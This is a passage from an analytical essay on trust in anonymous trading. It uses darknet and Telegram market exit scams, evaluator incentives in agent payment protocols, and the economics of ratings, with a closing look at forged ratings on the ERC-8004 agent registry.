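There are real reasons for the minimum, though. In that system, the evaluator would receive about two cents for a $5 job, while the blockchain's fee for its verdict could be one to five cents. At the same rate, a one-cent job would earn the evaluator four thousandths of a cent. The draft's sample code also needs five transactions to take a job from creation to payment. Ramji and colleagues put the average fee for settling an x402 payment at 1.7 cents, so five transactions at that price would cost 8.5 cents. AGIRAILS's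 *Fee model* describes a rival protocol that charges at least five cents per transaction.

Buyers can meet the minimum by bundling calls. The data buyer that makes 100 one-cent calls a second spends a dollar every second, so a $1 job would cover one second of data, but somebody would still have to judge each bundle. One developer in the thread keeps credit for tiny tasks off the blockchain and uses the blockchain only for larger ones, so the agents must trust whoever keeps the accounts. A buyer that checks its data every ten seconds and can lose at most $10 may be better off without escrow.

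### Who judges the work

How well escrow works depends on how accurately the evaluator judges the work. If the evaluator approves a share e of sloppy programs, a seller that does sloppy work earns 400e − 80 dollars on average. An honest seller whose work always passes earns $20, so sloppy work pays better once the evaluator approves more than a quarter of it. If the evaluator wrongly rejects one good program in twenty, the honest seller's average profit falls from $20 to zero.

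Decisions this reliable are harder to get for research, design or other work without a clear right answer. The developer who keeps credit off the blockchain reported that building a reliable evaluator for such tasks took many attempts. ThoughtProof, a company that sells verification, had three AI models judge the same 100 cases. The models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but only 40 of 50 borderline ones. ThoughtProof wrote the borderline cases itself. The test also measured only agreement, so the models could have agreed on wrong answers.

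An evaluator can end up judging a provider's history instead of its work, as happened with one job on a test network. The evaluator, a service called AHM, gave the job a D and marked its own confidence as "insufficient" because the provider's wallet had no transaction history, but approved the job anyway. ThoughtProof then reviewed and endorsed the decision, even though it had submitted the job itself. AHM's developer defended the approval on the grounds that a missing history isn't evidence of bad work, but it isn't evidence of good work either. An evaluator that relies on wallet history has little information about new providers, for whom buyers need escrow most.

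Another developer suggested letting evaluators decline to decide. AHM's developer objected that evaluators would use this option to avoid hard cases, and the participants agreed to keep only approval and rejection.

The way evaluators are paid can also bias them. The draft's sample code pays evaluators a fee only when they approve the work. AHM's developer recommended charging for rejections too, so that evaluators wouldn't lose income by rejecting bad work.

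### When the evaluator is a pseudonym too

An evaluator may be a wallet whose owner nobody knows. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists four ways to exploit this. A provider can bribe the evaluator or secretly be the evaluator. An attacker can fill the pool of evaluators with its own pseudonyms, or assign a dishonest evaluator to a job by getting a transaction processed just before the real assignment.

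The honesty condition also applies to evaluators. A seller that does sloppy work on the $400 program saves $300, so it can offer the evaluator a bribe of almost that much and still profit. An honest verdict on the job would earn the evaluator only $1.60 at the rates in the planned system. If other traders detect half of all false verdicts, the evaluator needs at least $600 at risk to make it refuse the bribe. If it is judging ten such jobs at once, it needs $6,000 at risk, because it could take ten bribes before anyone reacted.

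Developers in the thread *ERC-8183* propose three safeguards. Evaluators would put up a stake that they lose for bad verdicts. They would also have to wait before taking work, which would slow down anyone creating evaluators in bulk. Finally, the system would assign evaluators at random, favoring those with larger stakes, so that clients couldn't choose a friendly one.

Assigning evaluators at random works poorly if the provider learns too early who will judge its work. Suppose an attacker that sells software owns a tenth of the total stake. About one in ten of its jobs will go to an evaluator it controls. The draft standard fixes the evaluator's address when the client creates the job, so the attacker can tell which jobs these are, deliver nothing on them, and do good work on the rest. A safer design would name a contract as the evaluator and have it choose the actual judge at random after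 the provider has submitted the work.

Somebody must also prove a verdict false before the evaluator can lose its stake. This is easy when a program can recompute the answer, but then the program could have been the evaluator from the start. For work that needs judgment, another judge must decide whether the verdict was false, and that judge may also be pseudonymous.

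## When the party holding the money disappears

Escrow stops a seller from taking the money and sending nothing, but it gives the platform control of the money, and a darknet market's operator is pseudonymous too. Besides the payments in escrow, the operator controlled the site wallets where buyers kept money for future purchases and sellers left their earnings. Eschenbaum and Liebert note that users had only nominal control over these wallets, because the operator could cut off their access at any time. In a platform's exit scam, the operator blocks withdrawals, keeps all the money and shuts the site.

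### Four markets that kept the money

After police seized Silk Road on 2 October 2013, many of its traders moved to smaller markets such as Sheep Marketplace. Sheep's drug listings rose from 4,358 on 17 October to 8,457 on 30 October, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. A month later, Sheep's operator took the site offline and claimed that a hacker had stolen 5,400 bitcoins, worth about $5.6 million. SiliconANGLE (2013) reported estimates that almost 100,000 bitcoins were missing, worth more than $100 million. *Sheep Marketplace Owner Arrested While Trying to Buy Luxury House* (The Hacker News, 2015) put the theft at about $40 million. Users couldn't check any of these figures because they couldn't see the operator's accounts.

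Evolution was the largest darknet market in March 2015, with drug sales of over $4 million a week. When withdrawals slowed, the operators blamed a rush of large requests and promised a fix within 24 hours, as Krebs on Security (2015) reported. The site vanished before that deadline. A former staff member told DeepDotWeb, in *Evolution Market Staff Member* (2015), that the operators had switched off automatic withdrawals and were processing requests by hand.

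Estimates of the loss range from about $12 million, a guess by some of Evolution's merchants, to about $35 million. The higher figure comes from the former staff member, who said he had seen the transaction history and that escrow and wallets held about 130,000 bitcoins in total. Eschenbaum and Liebert's estimate of $34 million assumes the same number of bitcoins, so it may not be independent evidence. Several readers of the interview accused the staff member of changing his story on other matters.

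Evolution's sales offer a rough check on the two estimates. The lower estimate equals about three weeks of drug sales, which undelivered orders and ordinary balances could explain. The higher estimate equals more than eight weeks of sales, which would mean traders had left large sums idle in their wallets.

In March 2024, users of Incognito Market found they couldn't withdraw their money. The operator blamed changes to the withdrawal system, then demanded between $100 and $20,000 from each vendor to keep their records private, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The site had offered to encrypt users' messages automatically and delete them later. The operator mocked users for relying on the encryption, admitted that the messages still existed and threatened to publish 557,000 orders. A US court sentenced the operator, Rui-Siang Lin, to 30 years in prison in early 2026. The U.S. Attorney's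 Office for the Southern District of New York said he had stolen at least $1 million in deposits (*"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*).

Abacus, the largest Western market that accepted Bitcoin, went offline in early July 2025. Users had reported trouble with withdrawals since late June. The operator blamed an attack on the site and an influx of users from Archetyp, a rival that police had just seized, but most traders doubted this explanation. Daily deposits averaged $230,000 from 1 to 27 June, then $13,000 until 10 July, according to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*. The drop in deposits did not protect the money already on the site. TRM Labs considers an exit scam likely but can't rule out that police secretly seized the site.

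Withdrawal problems preceded the closures of the darknet markets Evolution, Incognito and Abacus. DarkOwl's *2025 – A Year of Constant Upheaval on the Dark Web* (2026) also lists sudden changes to escrow rules and increasingly vague or aggressive messages from staff as warning signs. Such signs can mislead, as they did before Evolution disappeared with its traders' money. Evolution had a reputation for stability, and traders worried about its rival Agora because it kept going offline under heavy traffic. Agora later let everyone withdraw their money.

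In *Dark Ending*, Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro (2023) followed six markets until they closed and found no indicator that clearly predicted a closure. Prices on one of them, Cartel Marketplace, fell in its final weeks. A vendor claimed that the operators had secretly cut prices and changed the stock quantities on listings. Lower prices would have attracted more orders and so brought more money into escrow.

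### Markets that closed with notice

Like Sheep, Black Market Reloaded received a rush of Silk Road traders. It couldn't handle the traffic, so it announced that it would close and gave users time to withdraw their money. White House Market announced its retirement on 1 October 2021, stopped taking orders and closed on 12 October. Even then, many users with open orders or disputes complained that they hadn't got their money back.

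Bhaskar and colleagues list 83 closed darknet markets, of which 37 ended in exit scams and 24 shut down voluntarily. Wang and colleagues count ten exit scams and six voluntary closures among 21 more recent cases. Both counts are less bleak than the view of Brett Johnson, who built an early cybercrime forum and told Krebs on Security that all darknet markets are exit scams unless the police get there first.

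Operators who returned the money gave up a large sum and could still be arrested. Dream Market closed voluntarily in 2019, but US authorities announced charges against its suspected main administrator seven years later, according to the DEA's *German Citizen Charged with Laundering Funds Linked to Prominent Darknet Marketplace* (2026). Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator who closes honestly may be able to carry its reputation to a new market.

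### How much an operator can safely hold

An operator that responds to profit compares the money it holds with the commissions it would earn by staying. Suppose a market has sales of S a week and charges a commission f. Each week there is a chance h that police, hackers or some other outside event will close it. The operator earns fS in the first week, has a 1 − h chance of earning it again in the second, and so on. Its expected total is

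fS + fS(1 − h) + fS(1 − h)² + … = fS / h

The operator gains more by leaving once it holds more money than it can expect to earn in commission by staying. Measured in weeks of sales, this limit is f / h, where f is the commission rate and h is the weekly chance that the market closes. With a 5% commission and a 2% weekly chance of closure, the market can expect to last 50 weeks and earn 5% of a week's sales in each, so the limit is two and a half weeks of sales.

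This is the earlier honesty condition, assuming that detection is certain, the operator has posted no deposit, and starting again is worth nothing to it. An operator that could open another market under a new name has less to lose, so its limit is lower. Running costs and impatience also lower the limit, while fear of a longer prison sentence raises it.

Darknet markets could easily reach this limit. If parcels took two weeks to arrive and every buyer used escrow, escrow would hold two weeks of sales, not counting the money in wallets.

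Incognito's figures illustrate the comparison its operator, Lin, may have made. The market charged a 5% commission and sold about $105 million of drugs in roughly three and a half years, so it earned about $30,000 a week. The $1 million Lin took equaled about 34 weeks of that income, so leaving paid better if he expected the market to last less than eight months.

The 2% chance of closure is only an illustration. The 83 markets in Bhaskar and colleagues' list operated for about 2,200 weeks in total. Police closed seven and hacks ended ten, a rate of about 0.8% a week, which would put the limit at 6.4 weeks of sales. But the count may understate the risk operators faced, because some may have fled shortly before the police would have caught them. The average also includes many small markets that police had little reason to pursue.

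### Why a rival's closure is dangerous

Steady growth gives an operator a reason to stay. If sales grow by 1% a week in the example above, future commissions are worth about five weeks of current sales instead of two and a half. A sudden rush of new users is more dangerous because it may not last.

Suppose a market sells $1 million a week and holds $2 million of its traders' money. Its future commissions are worth $2.5 million, so the operator stays. Then police close a rival, and the market's sales and holdings both double. If the operator expects the new traders to remain, its future commissions are worth $5 million, more than the $4 million it now holds, so it still stays. If it expects sales to fall back soon, its future commissions are worth little more than $2.5 million, and it gains more by leaving with the $4 million.

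When police seize a rival market, the operator may also fear that they will seize its own next. If the weekly chance of closure rises to 4%, future commissions are worth only $2.5 million, even if all the new traders stay.

Three of the exit scams fit this account. Sheep disappeared within two months of Silk Road's seizure. Evolution's monthly drug sales rose from $5.0 million in October 2014 to $11.5 million in December, after police closed Silk Road 2.0. Growth then slowed, with sales of $12.8 million in February, and the operators left in March. Abacus had its highest monthly sales, $6.3 million, in June 2025, when police seized Archetyp. But Black Market Reloaded and Agora had similar surges and let users withdraw their money, so a surge doesn't always lead to an exit scam.

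### How trade recovered

Bhaskar and colleagues counted 41,934 drug listings across the main markets just before Evolution vanished, nearly half of them on Evolution. Five weeks later, after Agora and several smaller markets had absorbed the trade, there were 43,622. After police closed Silk Road 2.0, combined monthly sales on Agora and Evolution reached $25.8 million by December 2014, about what all three markets had sold in September.

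These figures show that losing the largest market didn't stop people from trading, but not that anyone recovered their money or that users were right to trust the next operator. Vendors can list the same product on several markets, so the number of listings may have recovered before sales did. The online drug trade was growing quickly at the time and might have grown more without the exit scam. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that sellers who moved to Agora had to start again without their ratings.

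DarkOwl reports that vendors and buyers now assume every market will shut down, so they keep less money on each one and spread their trade across several.

### Sellers who leave with prepaid orders

A well-rated seller can also run an exit scam by collecting advance payments and delivering nothing. The seller of $400 software jobs earns $20 on each. If 20 clients pay it in advance, it holds $8,000, as much as it would earn from 400 honest jobs. On darknet markets, a good rating made this easier because trusted sellers could ask for payment before delivery. Buyers also had no reason to complain until a parcel was late, so orders kept arriving in the meantime.

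A seller planning to leave can attract more orders by cutting prices. The former Evolution staff member, who also sold drugs, said in his interview that he would soon stop selling and was holding a half-price sale on Agora. One reader complained that he now required everyone to pay in advance. The seller may have delivered every order, but buyers could not tell his sale from the start of an exit scam.

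Bhaskar and colleagues sorted 32,574 negative ratings by cause and found that 28.7% concerned scams, or about 0.7% of all ratings on the four markets they examined. These figures count orders, not money, and include scams by sellers who had no plans to leave. Sellers with more bad ratings were more likely to leave the market. Buyers may have driven them out, or the sellers may have stopped delivering because they had already decided to go.

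### Markets that guarantee their merchants

Chinese-language "guarantee" markets on the messaging app Telegram combine escrow with deposits. Their merchants mostly sell money laundering, stolen data and tools for fraud. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes how they work:

1. A merchant registers with the operator and pays a deposit. This is often thousands of dollars for cybercrime services and can be tens of thousands or more for money laundering.
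2. The operator gives the merchant a chat room where customers can make contact.
3. When a customer agrees to a deal, both sides join a shared room with an administrator, and the payment goes into escrow.
4. If they disagree, the administrator decides who gets the payment and can use the merchant's deposit as well.

The deposit helps a customer trust a merchant that has no track record. A merchant that cheats and returns under a new name has to pay another deposit. RUSI notes that the operator can use the deposit to compensate customers if a merchant doesn't deliver.

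These markets have handled far more money than the darknet drug markets. Huione Guarantee processed over $27 billion before Telegram closed it in May 2025, and Tudou Guarantee processed about $12 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. The totals can count the same money more than once. For example, only $8.9 billion of Xinbi's $17.9 billion was incoming payments.

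Trade moved elsewhere after these closures too, and Huione directed its merchants to Tudou. By January 2026, Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month, according to figures quoted in Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (2026). The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) reported that Tudou stopped its Telegram trading that month.

Deposits protect customers from merchants but give the operator more reason to steal. The operator releases escrow payments when a deal ends but holds deposits for as long as the merchants stay. If 1,000 merchants each deposit $10,000, the operator holds $10 million before anyone buys anything. At a 5% commission and a 2% weekly chance of closure, the market would need sales of $4 million a week for its expected future commissions to match the deposits alone.

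### Limiting what an agent can lose

Like a darknet trader, an agent that keeps its money in a wallet hosted by a marketplace risks losing it if the marketplace disappears. The risk depends on whether the intermediary can move the money without the agent's signature. A service that sells prepaid credit holds the buyer's money, but an x402 facilitator doesn't if it only submits payments the buyer has signed, for a fixed amount to a named seller.

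Fast delivery by agents reduces how much a platform can steal. If it holds each payment for an hour, its escrow contains less than 1% of a week's sales. But payment intermediaries often charge much less than darknet markets did, so they have less future income to lose by stealing. With a commission of 0.1% and a 2% weekly chance of closure, stealing pays more than staying open once the escrow exceeds a twentieth of a week's sales, or about eight hours' worth. A platform charging that little shouldn't hold payments for jobs that take days.

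An owner can cap how much an agent keeps on any one platform, which limits the owner's loss even if the police take the money. *Updating Escrow* notes that Silk Road's users lost millions of dollars held in escrow when police seized the site. The cap does little to reduce the operator's temptation to steal, though, because 10,000 agents with $100 each still leave the operator holding $1 million. Agents would also need to know the platform's total holdings and weekly sales. An escrow service with a 5% commission and only $10,000 in weekly sales would be a poor choice for the $50,000 server purchase, because at a 2% weekly chance of closure its future commissions are worth just $25,000, less than the operator could steal.

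Agents should also withdraw earnings as soon as they arrive and stop depositing when a withdrawal is late. Abacus's users reacted within days, and software could react within seconds. A successful small withdrawal is weak evidence that the remaining money is safe, because an operator planning to leave can keep paying small requests while blocking large ones. If thousands of agents follow the same rule, a brief fault at an honest platform could set off a rush to withdraw, and an attacker could trigger such a rush by slowing the site down.

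Incognito's users lost control of their records as well as their money. An agent's order history could reveal its owner's suppliers or trading strategy. The agent should encrypt sensitive messages with the recipient's key before sending them, because it can't check whether a platform has encrypted or deleted anything.

Traders can stay pseudonymous while using a holder with a known legal identity, such as a licensed payment company. Its customers can sue it, and it can't easily return under a new name. Criminal punishment alone is slow. According to ForkLog, Sheep's founder received his nine-year sentence in 2017, more than three years after the market closed.

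Another option is a blockchain contract that releases money only under fixed rules. This removes the operator's temptation only if nobody can change the code or redirect the payments, so an agent should check whether the developers have kept a key that lets them do either.

Removing the operator leaves the risk of faulty code. James Zhong stole over 50,000 bitcoins from Silk Road by using nine accounts to send rapid transactions that tricked its withdrawal system, according to The Block's *Silk Road hacker sentenced for multibillion dollar bitcoin fraud*. An operator that notices such a theft can suspend withdrawals and fix the software. If nobody can change a contract, a thief can keep exploiting the same mistake until the money is gone. The thief could even be the developer who wrote the code, and the public ledger wouldn't reveal it.

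## What ratings achieve in anonymous markets

Ratings, unlike escrow and deposits, don't require a person or a program to hold money that somebody may steal. After a deal the buyer publishes a score, and later buyers can avoid sellers with bad scores. Records from darknet markets show how honestly sellers behave when buyers can rate them but can't sue them. These records don't isolate the effect of ratings, because most of the markets also offered escrow.

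### How often buyers complained

Bhaskar and colleagues collected the ratings of about 1.57 million drug sales on five darknet markets between 2011 and 2016. Most orders were small, with median prices between £36 and £45. The share of bad ratings ranged from 1.2% on the original Silk Road to 2.9% on a later market called Nucleus. These shares are higher than the 0.3% of negative ratings found in a study of eBay that they cite, but still low for buyers with no legal remedy.

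Street dealers seem to have cheated more than online sellers. Between 1981 and 2003, undercover US police bought drugs on the street and sent them to laboratories. About 8% of the heroin purchases and 7% of the cocaine purchases were rip-offs. On each of the five online markets, at most 3.2% of heroin ratings and 3.8% of cocaine ratings were bad. The comparison favors the online markets, though, because a laboratory can detect weak drugs that a buyer may not notice.

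Delivery problems, which a buyer can easily observe, accounted for 60.2% of the bad ratings, and poor quality for only 6.6%. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that the drugs were good, but it may also mean that buyers couldn't judge their purity. An agent that buys price records has the same difficulty. It would notice an empty file but might not notice invented prices, so its ratings would mostly measure delivery.

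*Scamming and the reputation of drug dealers on Darknet Markets* (Espinosa, 2019) analysed every offer on Hansa, then the second-largest market, on one day in March 2017. For three types of drug, the average chance that a randomly chosen seller would send the order was a little over 83%. The remaining risk, just under 17%, is much higher than the complaints suggest, but both figures can be right because buyers who avoid badly rated sellers run a lower risk. Espinosa warns that the analysis could overstate or understate the effect of ratings, because honest sellers may differ from dishonest ones in ways the data don't show, and a market that works well may attract more cheats.

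### What a bad rating costs a seller

Bhaskar and colleagues followed 5,094 sellers on four markets month by month and compared each seller's sales with its own sales in other months. If 10% of a seller's ratings were bad in one month, its sales were about 20% lower in the next. Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave before the market closed.

Some of that drop may have another cause, such as low stock, which can make a vendor ship late and also sell less the following month. The sample also includes only sellers with at least three consecutive months of sales, which leaves out anyone who opened an account, took a few payments and vanished.

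A penalty of this size deters cheating only if most cheated buyers report it. Suppose a vendor sells 100 orders a month at $50 each, and the goods cost $25 per order. It saves $250 by sending nothing to ten buyers. If every buyer leaves a rating, 10% of the ratings are bad, and the vendor loses about 20 sales the next month, or $500 of profit. If only two of the ten cheated buyers complain, it loses about four sales, or $100. Cheating then pays unless sales stay down for at least two and a half months.

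### What an established name is worth

*Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that Silk Road sellers with better rating histories charged more and sold faster than sellers with bad histories or none. This matches evidence from other online sales. In a study with about 176,000 observations, Przepiorka (2013) found that sellers invest about as much in building a good reputation as buyers pay for one, as Shapiro's model predicts. But sellers with good ratings may also have better goods or answer messages faster, so ratings may not explain all of the higher price.

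Evolution's exit scam in March 2015 allowed a better test, because about a tenth of its sellers moved to Agora, where they had to start without ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified these sellers by their public encryption keys and compared each one's price for the same drug in the same quantity before and after the move. They used the prices of sellers already on Agora to adjust for general price changes.

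The newly arrived sellers' prices fell gradually. After seven to nine weeks they were up to 9% lower on average, and after 12 to 13 weeks the difference had disappeared. A new seller on Agora normally needed about that long to earn a high rating.

Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that a good reputation was worth $1,650 a week to a seller. The average order was 7 grams at $36.50 a gram, or about $255. These sellers' ratings had been 8.8% higher before the move than just after it, and a 1% better rating raised the price by about 1%, so a good reputation added roughly $22 to each order. Counting one order per review gives 40 orders a week, or about $900. Some buyers didn't leave reviews, so actual sales were higher, and using the sales figures gives $1,650.

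The weekly figure is less certain than the fall in prices. The estimated effect of ratings on price is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so by the usual 5% standard the data can't rule out zero. The move also wiped out the sellers' written reviews and sales counts, so the fall in prices reflects the loss of their whole record, not just the score. Some sellers may also have cut prices to raise cash after losing money to Evolution. Eschenbaum and Liebert considered whether the sellers were discounting to win customers, but found no change in how fast they made sales.

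The honesty condition depends instead on how much a seller loses in total before its new name is as good as the old one. Eschenbaum and Liebert put this loss at $4,800 on average, or $2,900 if they count reviews instead of sales. If the goods cost the seller half their sale price, it saves about $128 by not sending an average order. It therefore gains by cheating once it holds about 38 prepaid orders, which is less than a week's trade for sellers who had been receiving 40 reviews a week.

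A seller who actually cheated would probably lose more than $4,800, because they would have to abandon their key as well as their account. The sellers from Evolution kept their keys, so their old customers could find them again.

### The same question on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that measured the value of a seller's reputation. Co-author John Swanson, an established dealer in old postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one randomly chosen lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under one of seven new accounts. He listed the two lots in different weeks and gave buyers the same service under every name.

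Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under his usual name and 56% of those he listed under the new accounts. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name, or $1.23 on a typical lot, though the data fit anything from no premium to about 18%. Some of the difference may have come from people who already knew Swanson. Past customers who had rated him made up 24% of the bidders under his usual name and 11% under the new ones, counting each bidder once per lot.

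The 8.1% premium is close to the 9% that Evolution's sellers lost, even though eBay's buyers have legal protection and darknet buyers don't. This is only weak evidence that courts make no difference, because the postcards sold for about $15 and the average drug order for about $255, and because the drug sellers had already begun to rebuild their ratings when their prices were lowest.

### Why simple correlations find so little

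Many researchers have compared sellers' ratings with their prices and found small effects or none. Espinosa found that 10% more positive ratings on Hansa went with prices 0.3% to 0.6% higher. Eschenbaum and Liebert ran the same kind of comparison on their own data and found almost no effect overall, whereas the natural experiment had found that a 1% better rating raised prices by 1%.

One explanation is that prices also affect ratings. Buyers who pay high prices expect more and may rate more harshly, which would lower the scores of expensive sellers and hide the benefit of a good rating.

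Scores also vary too little to reveal much. New and mature sellers on Agora differed by only two or three points out of 100, so comparing their scores can't show what having a record at all is worth. When Evolution closed, sellers who had been among the best lost their whole record. Before the closure, their most common rating was 99.5 or above. In the month after, it was 93 to 93.5, which put a seller in the bottom 15%.

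In *The Risk Creates the Reward*, Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025) analysed 10,465 sales by 82 vendors on the market Silk Road 3.1 and tracked how each vendor's prices changed as its ratings rose and fell. Overall, they found that ratings had no effect on prices. A meta-analysis they cite found that good ratings raise prices on average, but in about 41% of the studies it covered, good ratings made no difference or were associated with lower prices.

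Ratings mattered more for drugs whose quality was hard to check. Buyers can recognise prescription pills by their packaging and markings, but not heroin or cocaine. When a vendor's share of five-star ratings rose by ten points, its prices for non-prescription drugs rose by about 7% relative to those for prescription drugs. For a ten-point rise in positive written reviews, the difference was about 8%. When Holtkamp and colleagues measured prices by weight, only the result for written reviews remained significant.

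If agents respond in the same way, a good rating will add little to the price of a file that a program can test, but more to the price of research or advice, which buyers also find hardest to rate accurately.

### What high scores leave out

On Silk Road 3.1, 90.7% of sales received five stars. Scores can be this high even when ratings work. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) points out that a perfect rating system would produce uniformly high scores, because nobody would buy from a seller with a bad rating and only sellers without one would stay in business.

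eBay's own records show that many unhappy buyers say nothing, however. In October 2011, its US site handled 44 million transactions. Buyers opened a formal dispute over 1% of them but left negative feedback on only 0.39%, so at least six in ten disputes produced no negative rating. Buyers who never came back to eBay were especially unlikely to leave feedback.

Some buyers withhold criticism because they fear retaliation. A darknet buyer has to give the seller a postal address, and Eschenbaum and Liebert suggest this may discourage bad reviews. A seller can also refuse a refund or a replacement to anyone who complains. On eBay, sellers could answer a bad rating with one of their own. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change at eBay that reduced this strategic bias in buyers' ratings. After the change, buyers became more satisfied, but sellers didn't leave in greater numbers, which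 suggests that those who stayed had started to behave better.

Many satisfied buyers don't leave ratings either. In an early study that Resnick and colleagues cite, only half of eBay's buyers left feedback. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, found that buyers are more likely to rate a seller's early sales than its later ones. If a well-rated seller then receives a bad rating, other buyers become more willing to leave ratings, especially if they were unhappy too. A trusted seller may therefore cheat for a while before anyone complains, then receive many complaints at once. In the honesty condition, this lowers d for the sellers that can take the most by cheating.

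Agents could rate every purchase automatically, and most have no home address where a seller could threaten them. But a seller could still refuse to serve an agent that rated it badly. Checking a purchase also costs money, while the benefit of an accurate rating goes mainly to other buyers.

Ratings are also a poor guide to newcomers, because the worst sellers disappear from the data. On Agora, a sizeable share of new sellers left within 80 to 200 days, and most of those who left had low ratings. Some may have returned under other names. Eschenbaum and Liebert linked accounts by their names and encryption keys, so they couldn't recognise a seller who had changed both. If 2% of a market's ratings are bad, the risk of buying from an unknown seller may therefore be much higher than 2%.

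Researchers disagree about how far to trust such systems. Przepiorka and colleagues conclude that reputation can sustain cooperation on a large scale without law enforcement. Arbel (2019) argues for "great caution" before letting ratings replace the law, because ratings can be distorted. Zajacz (2017) thinks Silk Road's norms were too weak to control the behavior its anonymity allowed. The sales figures support a middle position. Sellers with good ratings had something to lose by cheating, but often less than they could take from a week's prepaid orders.

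### What ratings need in order to work

Like a price premium, a rating deters cheating only while the seller expects to make more sales. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) note in *Reputation transferability across contexts* that darknet markets rarely lasted longer than a year. A rating on a market about to close is worth little unless the seller can take it elsewhere, and sellers on Evolution could only partly do so. In the $50,000 server purchase, the buyer will never return, so a bad rating deters the seller only by putting off other customers.

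Buyers also have to see a seller's ratings for them to have an effect. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of Swanson's new accounts one or two negative ratings, compared them with three clean ones across 35 pairs of lots, and found no measurable effect. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to see the negatives. Resnick and colleagues think most didn't. A later study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

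The buyers were ignoring useful evidence. Real eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings received a neutral or negative rating on 2.5% of sales if they already had one, compared with 0.7% if they had none. Software can read a seller's whole record before every purchase, but it may ignore the same evidence if its owner tells it to look only at the average rating.

Finally, starting again under a new name has to cost the seller more than it can take before buyers notice the cheating. The seller of one-cent data calls can take $3,600 if buyers need an hour to detect invented prices. If it can charge 8% more under an established name than a newcomer can, the name is worth about $288 an hour. Rebuilding the name must then take at least 12.5 hours to make cheating unprofitable. If buyers check the data every ten seconds, the seller can take only $10, and a little over two minutes is enough. Both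 times apply only if a new seller has to earn its ratings from real customers.

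## How ratings are forged and erased

Sellers can also get good ratings without serving anyone, by posting praise from their own wallets. They can pay unhappy buyers to withdraw complaints, and they can post bad ratings about a rival. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) proves that traders who stay in a market long enough almost never cooperate if they can erase entries from their own records. The same holds if they can add entries and the records sometimes contain errors.

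### Why editable records destroy cooperation

In Pei's model, as in Friedman and Resnick's, players from a large population meet in random pairs. Each player's action produces a signal, such as a good or bad rating, which goes into that player's record. Before meeting the next partner, a player can edit the record. The partner sees only the edited version and doesn't know how long the player has been in the game or what it changed.

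If players can erase signals but not invent them, a player can always keep its current record by deleting whatever the next round adds. The payoff it can expect from staying in the game therefore never falls, and others can't punish it for cheating. They can only reward it for cooperating, by treating it better each time, but the rewards run out because its expected payoff has an upper limit.

The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table show how soon this happens. A player gives up 1 point by cooperating, and no round pays more than 2. If the player values each round at 90% of the one before, its future is worth between 0 and 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 points. Giving up a point now is worthwhile only if it raises the value of the player's future, counted from the next round, by at least 1/0.9 = 1.11 points. So the player can expect to cooperate at most 20/1.11 = 18 times, however long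 it stays. If players last 1,000 rounds on average, they cooperate less than 2% of the time. More patient players have a higher limit, but they still cooperate in a negligible share of rounds if they last much longer than they plan ahead.

Adding signals has the opposite effect. If a better record would help a player later, it can give itself that record now, so its prospects never improve. Others can only punish it for cheating, not reward it for cooperating. Punishment alone is enough if records are perfectly accurate. Everyone can cooperate as long as neither partner's record shows cheating, and an honest player never loses anything.

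The threat of a bad rating eventually stops deterring cheating if any rating that can follow cheating can also follow honest work. An honest player then occasionally gets an undeserved bad rating, which lowers its prospects. Once those prospects are near their lowest possible level, the player has little left to lose by cheating. Agents' ratings are likely to contain such errors, since a buyer may blame the seller for a network fault.

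Players who leave very soon don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. Between these extremes, some cooperation can survive if players are patient and the ratings are accurate enough. If players can only erase signals, they must also gain more from cheating against a cooperator than against another cheat. The opposite must hold if they can only add signals.

In Pei's example of erasing ratings, players are either juniors, who have no good rating yet, or seniors, who have at least one. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors cheat everyone. Juniors cooperate so that they can become seniors and benefit from the cooperation of later juniors. If players live too long, nearly everyone is a senior, and there are too few juniors to make becoming one worthwhile. A market that sustains cooperation may therefore still be far from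 honest.

In the earlier table, a player gains exactly one point by cheating either kind of partner, so neither condition holds. Pei shows that with such payoffs, if each rating depends only on the rated player's own action, players never cooperate, whatever their lifespan. This is true at least for outcomes that persist when players' preferences differ slightly and those differences are private.

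The main result also holds when partners see only a summary of the record, such as an average. But it assumes that players can add unlimited signals for free. Pei leaves open whether the result still holds when players can add only a limited number each round. The cost of forging a rating therefore matters, and it could be measured using ERC-8004.

### Ratings on the agent registries

The ERC-8004 rating registry makes ratings hard to erase. When a reviewer revokes a rating, the ledger keeps it and marks it as revoked. Ratings are easy to add because any wallet can rate any agent except one it owns or operates.

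Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, along with the files attached to the ratings, the transaction fees and related x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
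| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after cleaning | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of an attack | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

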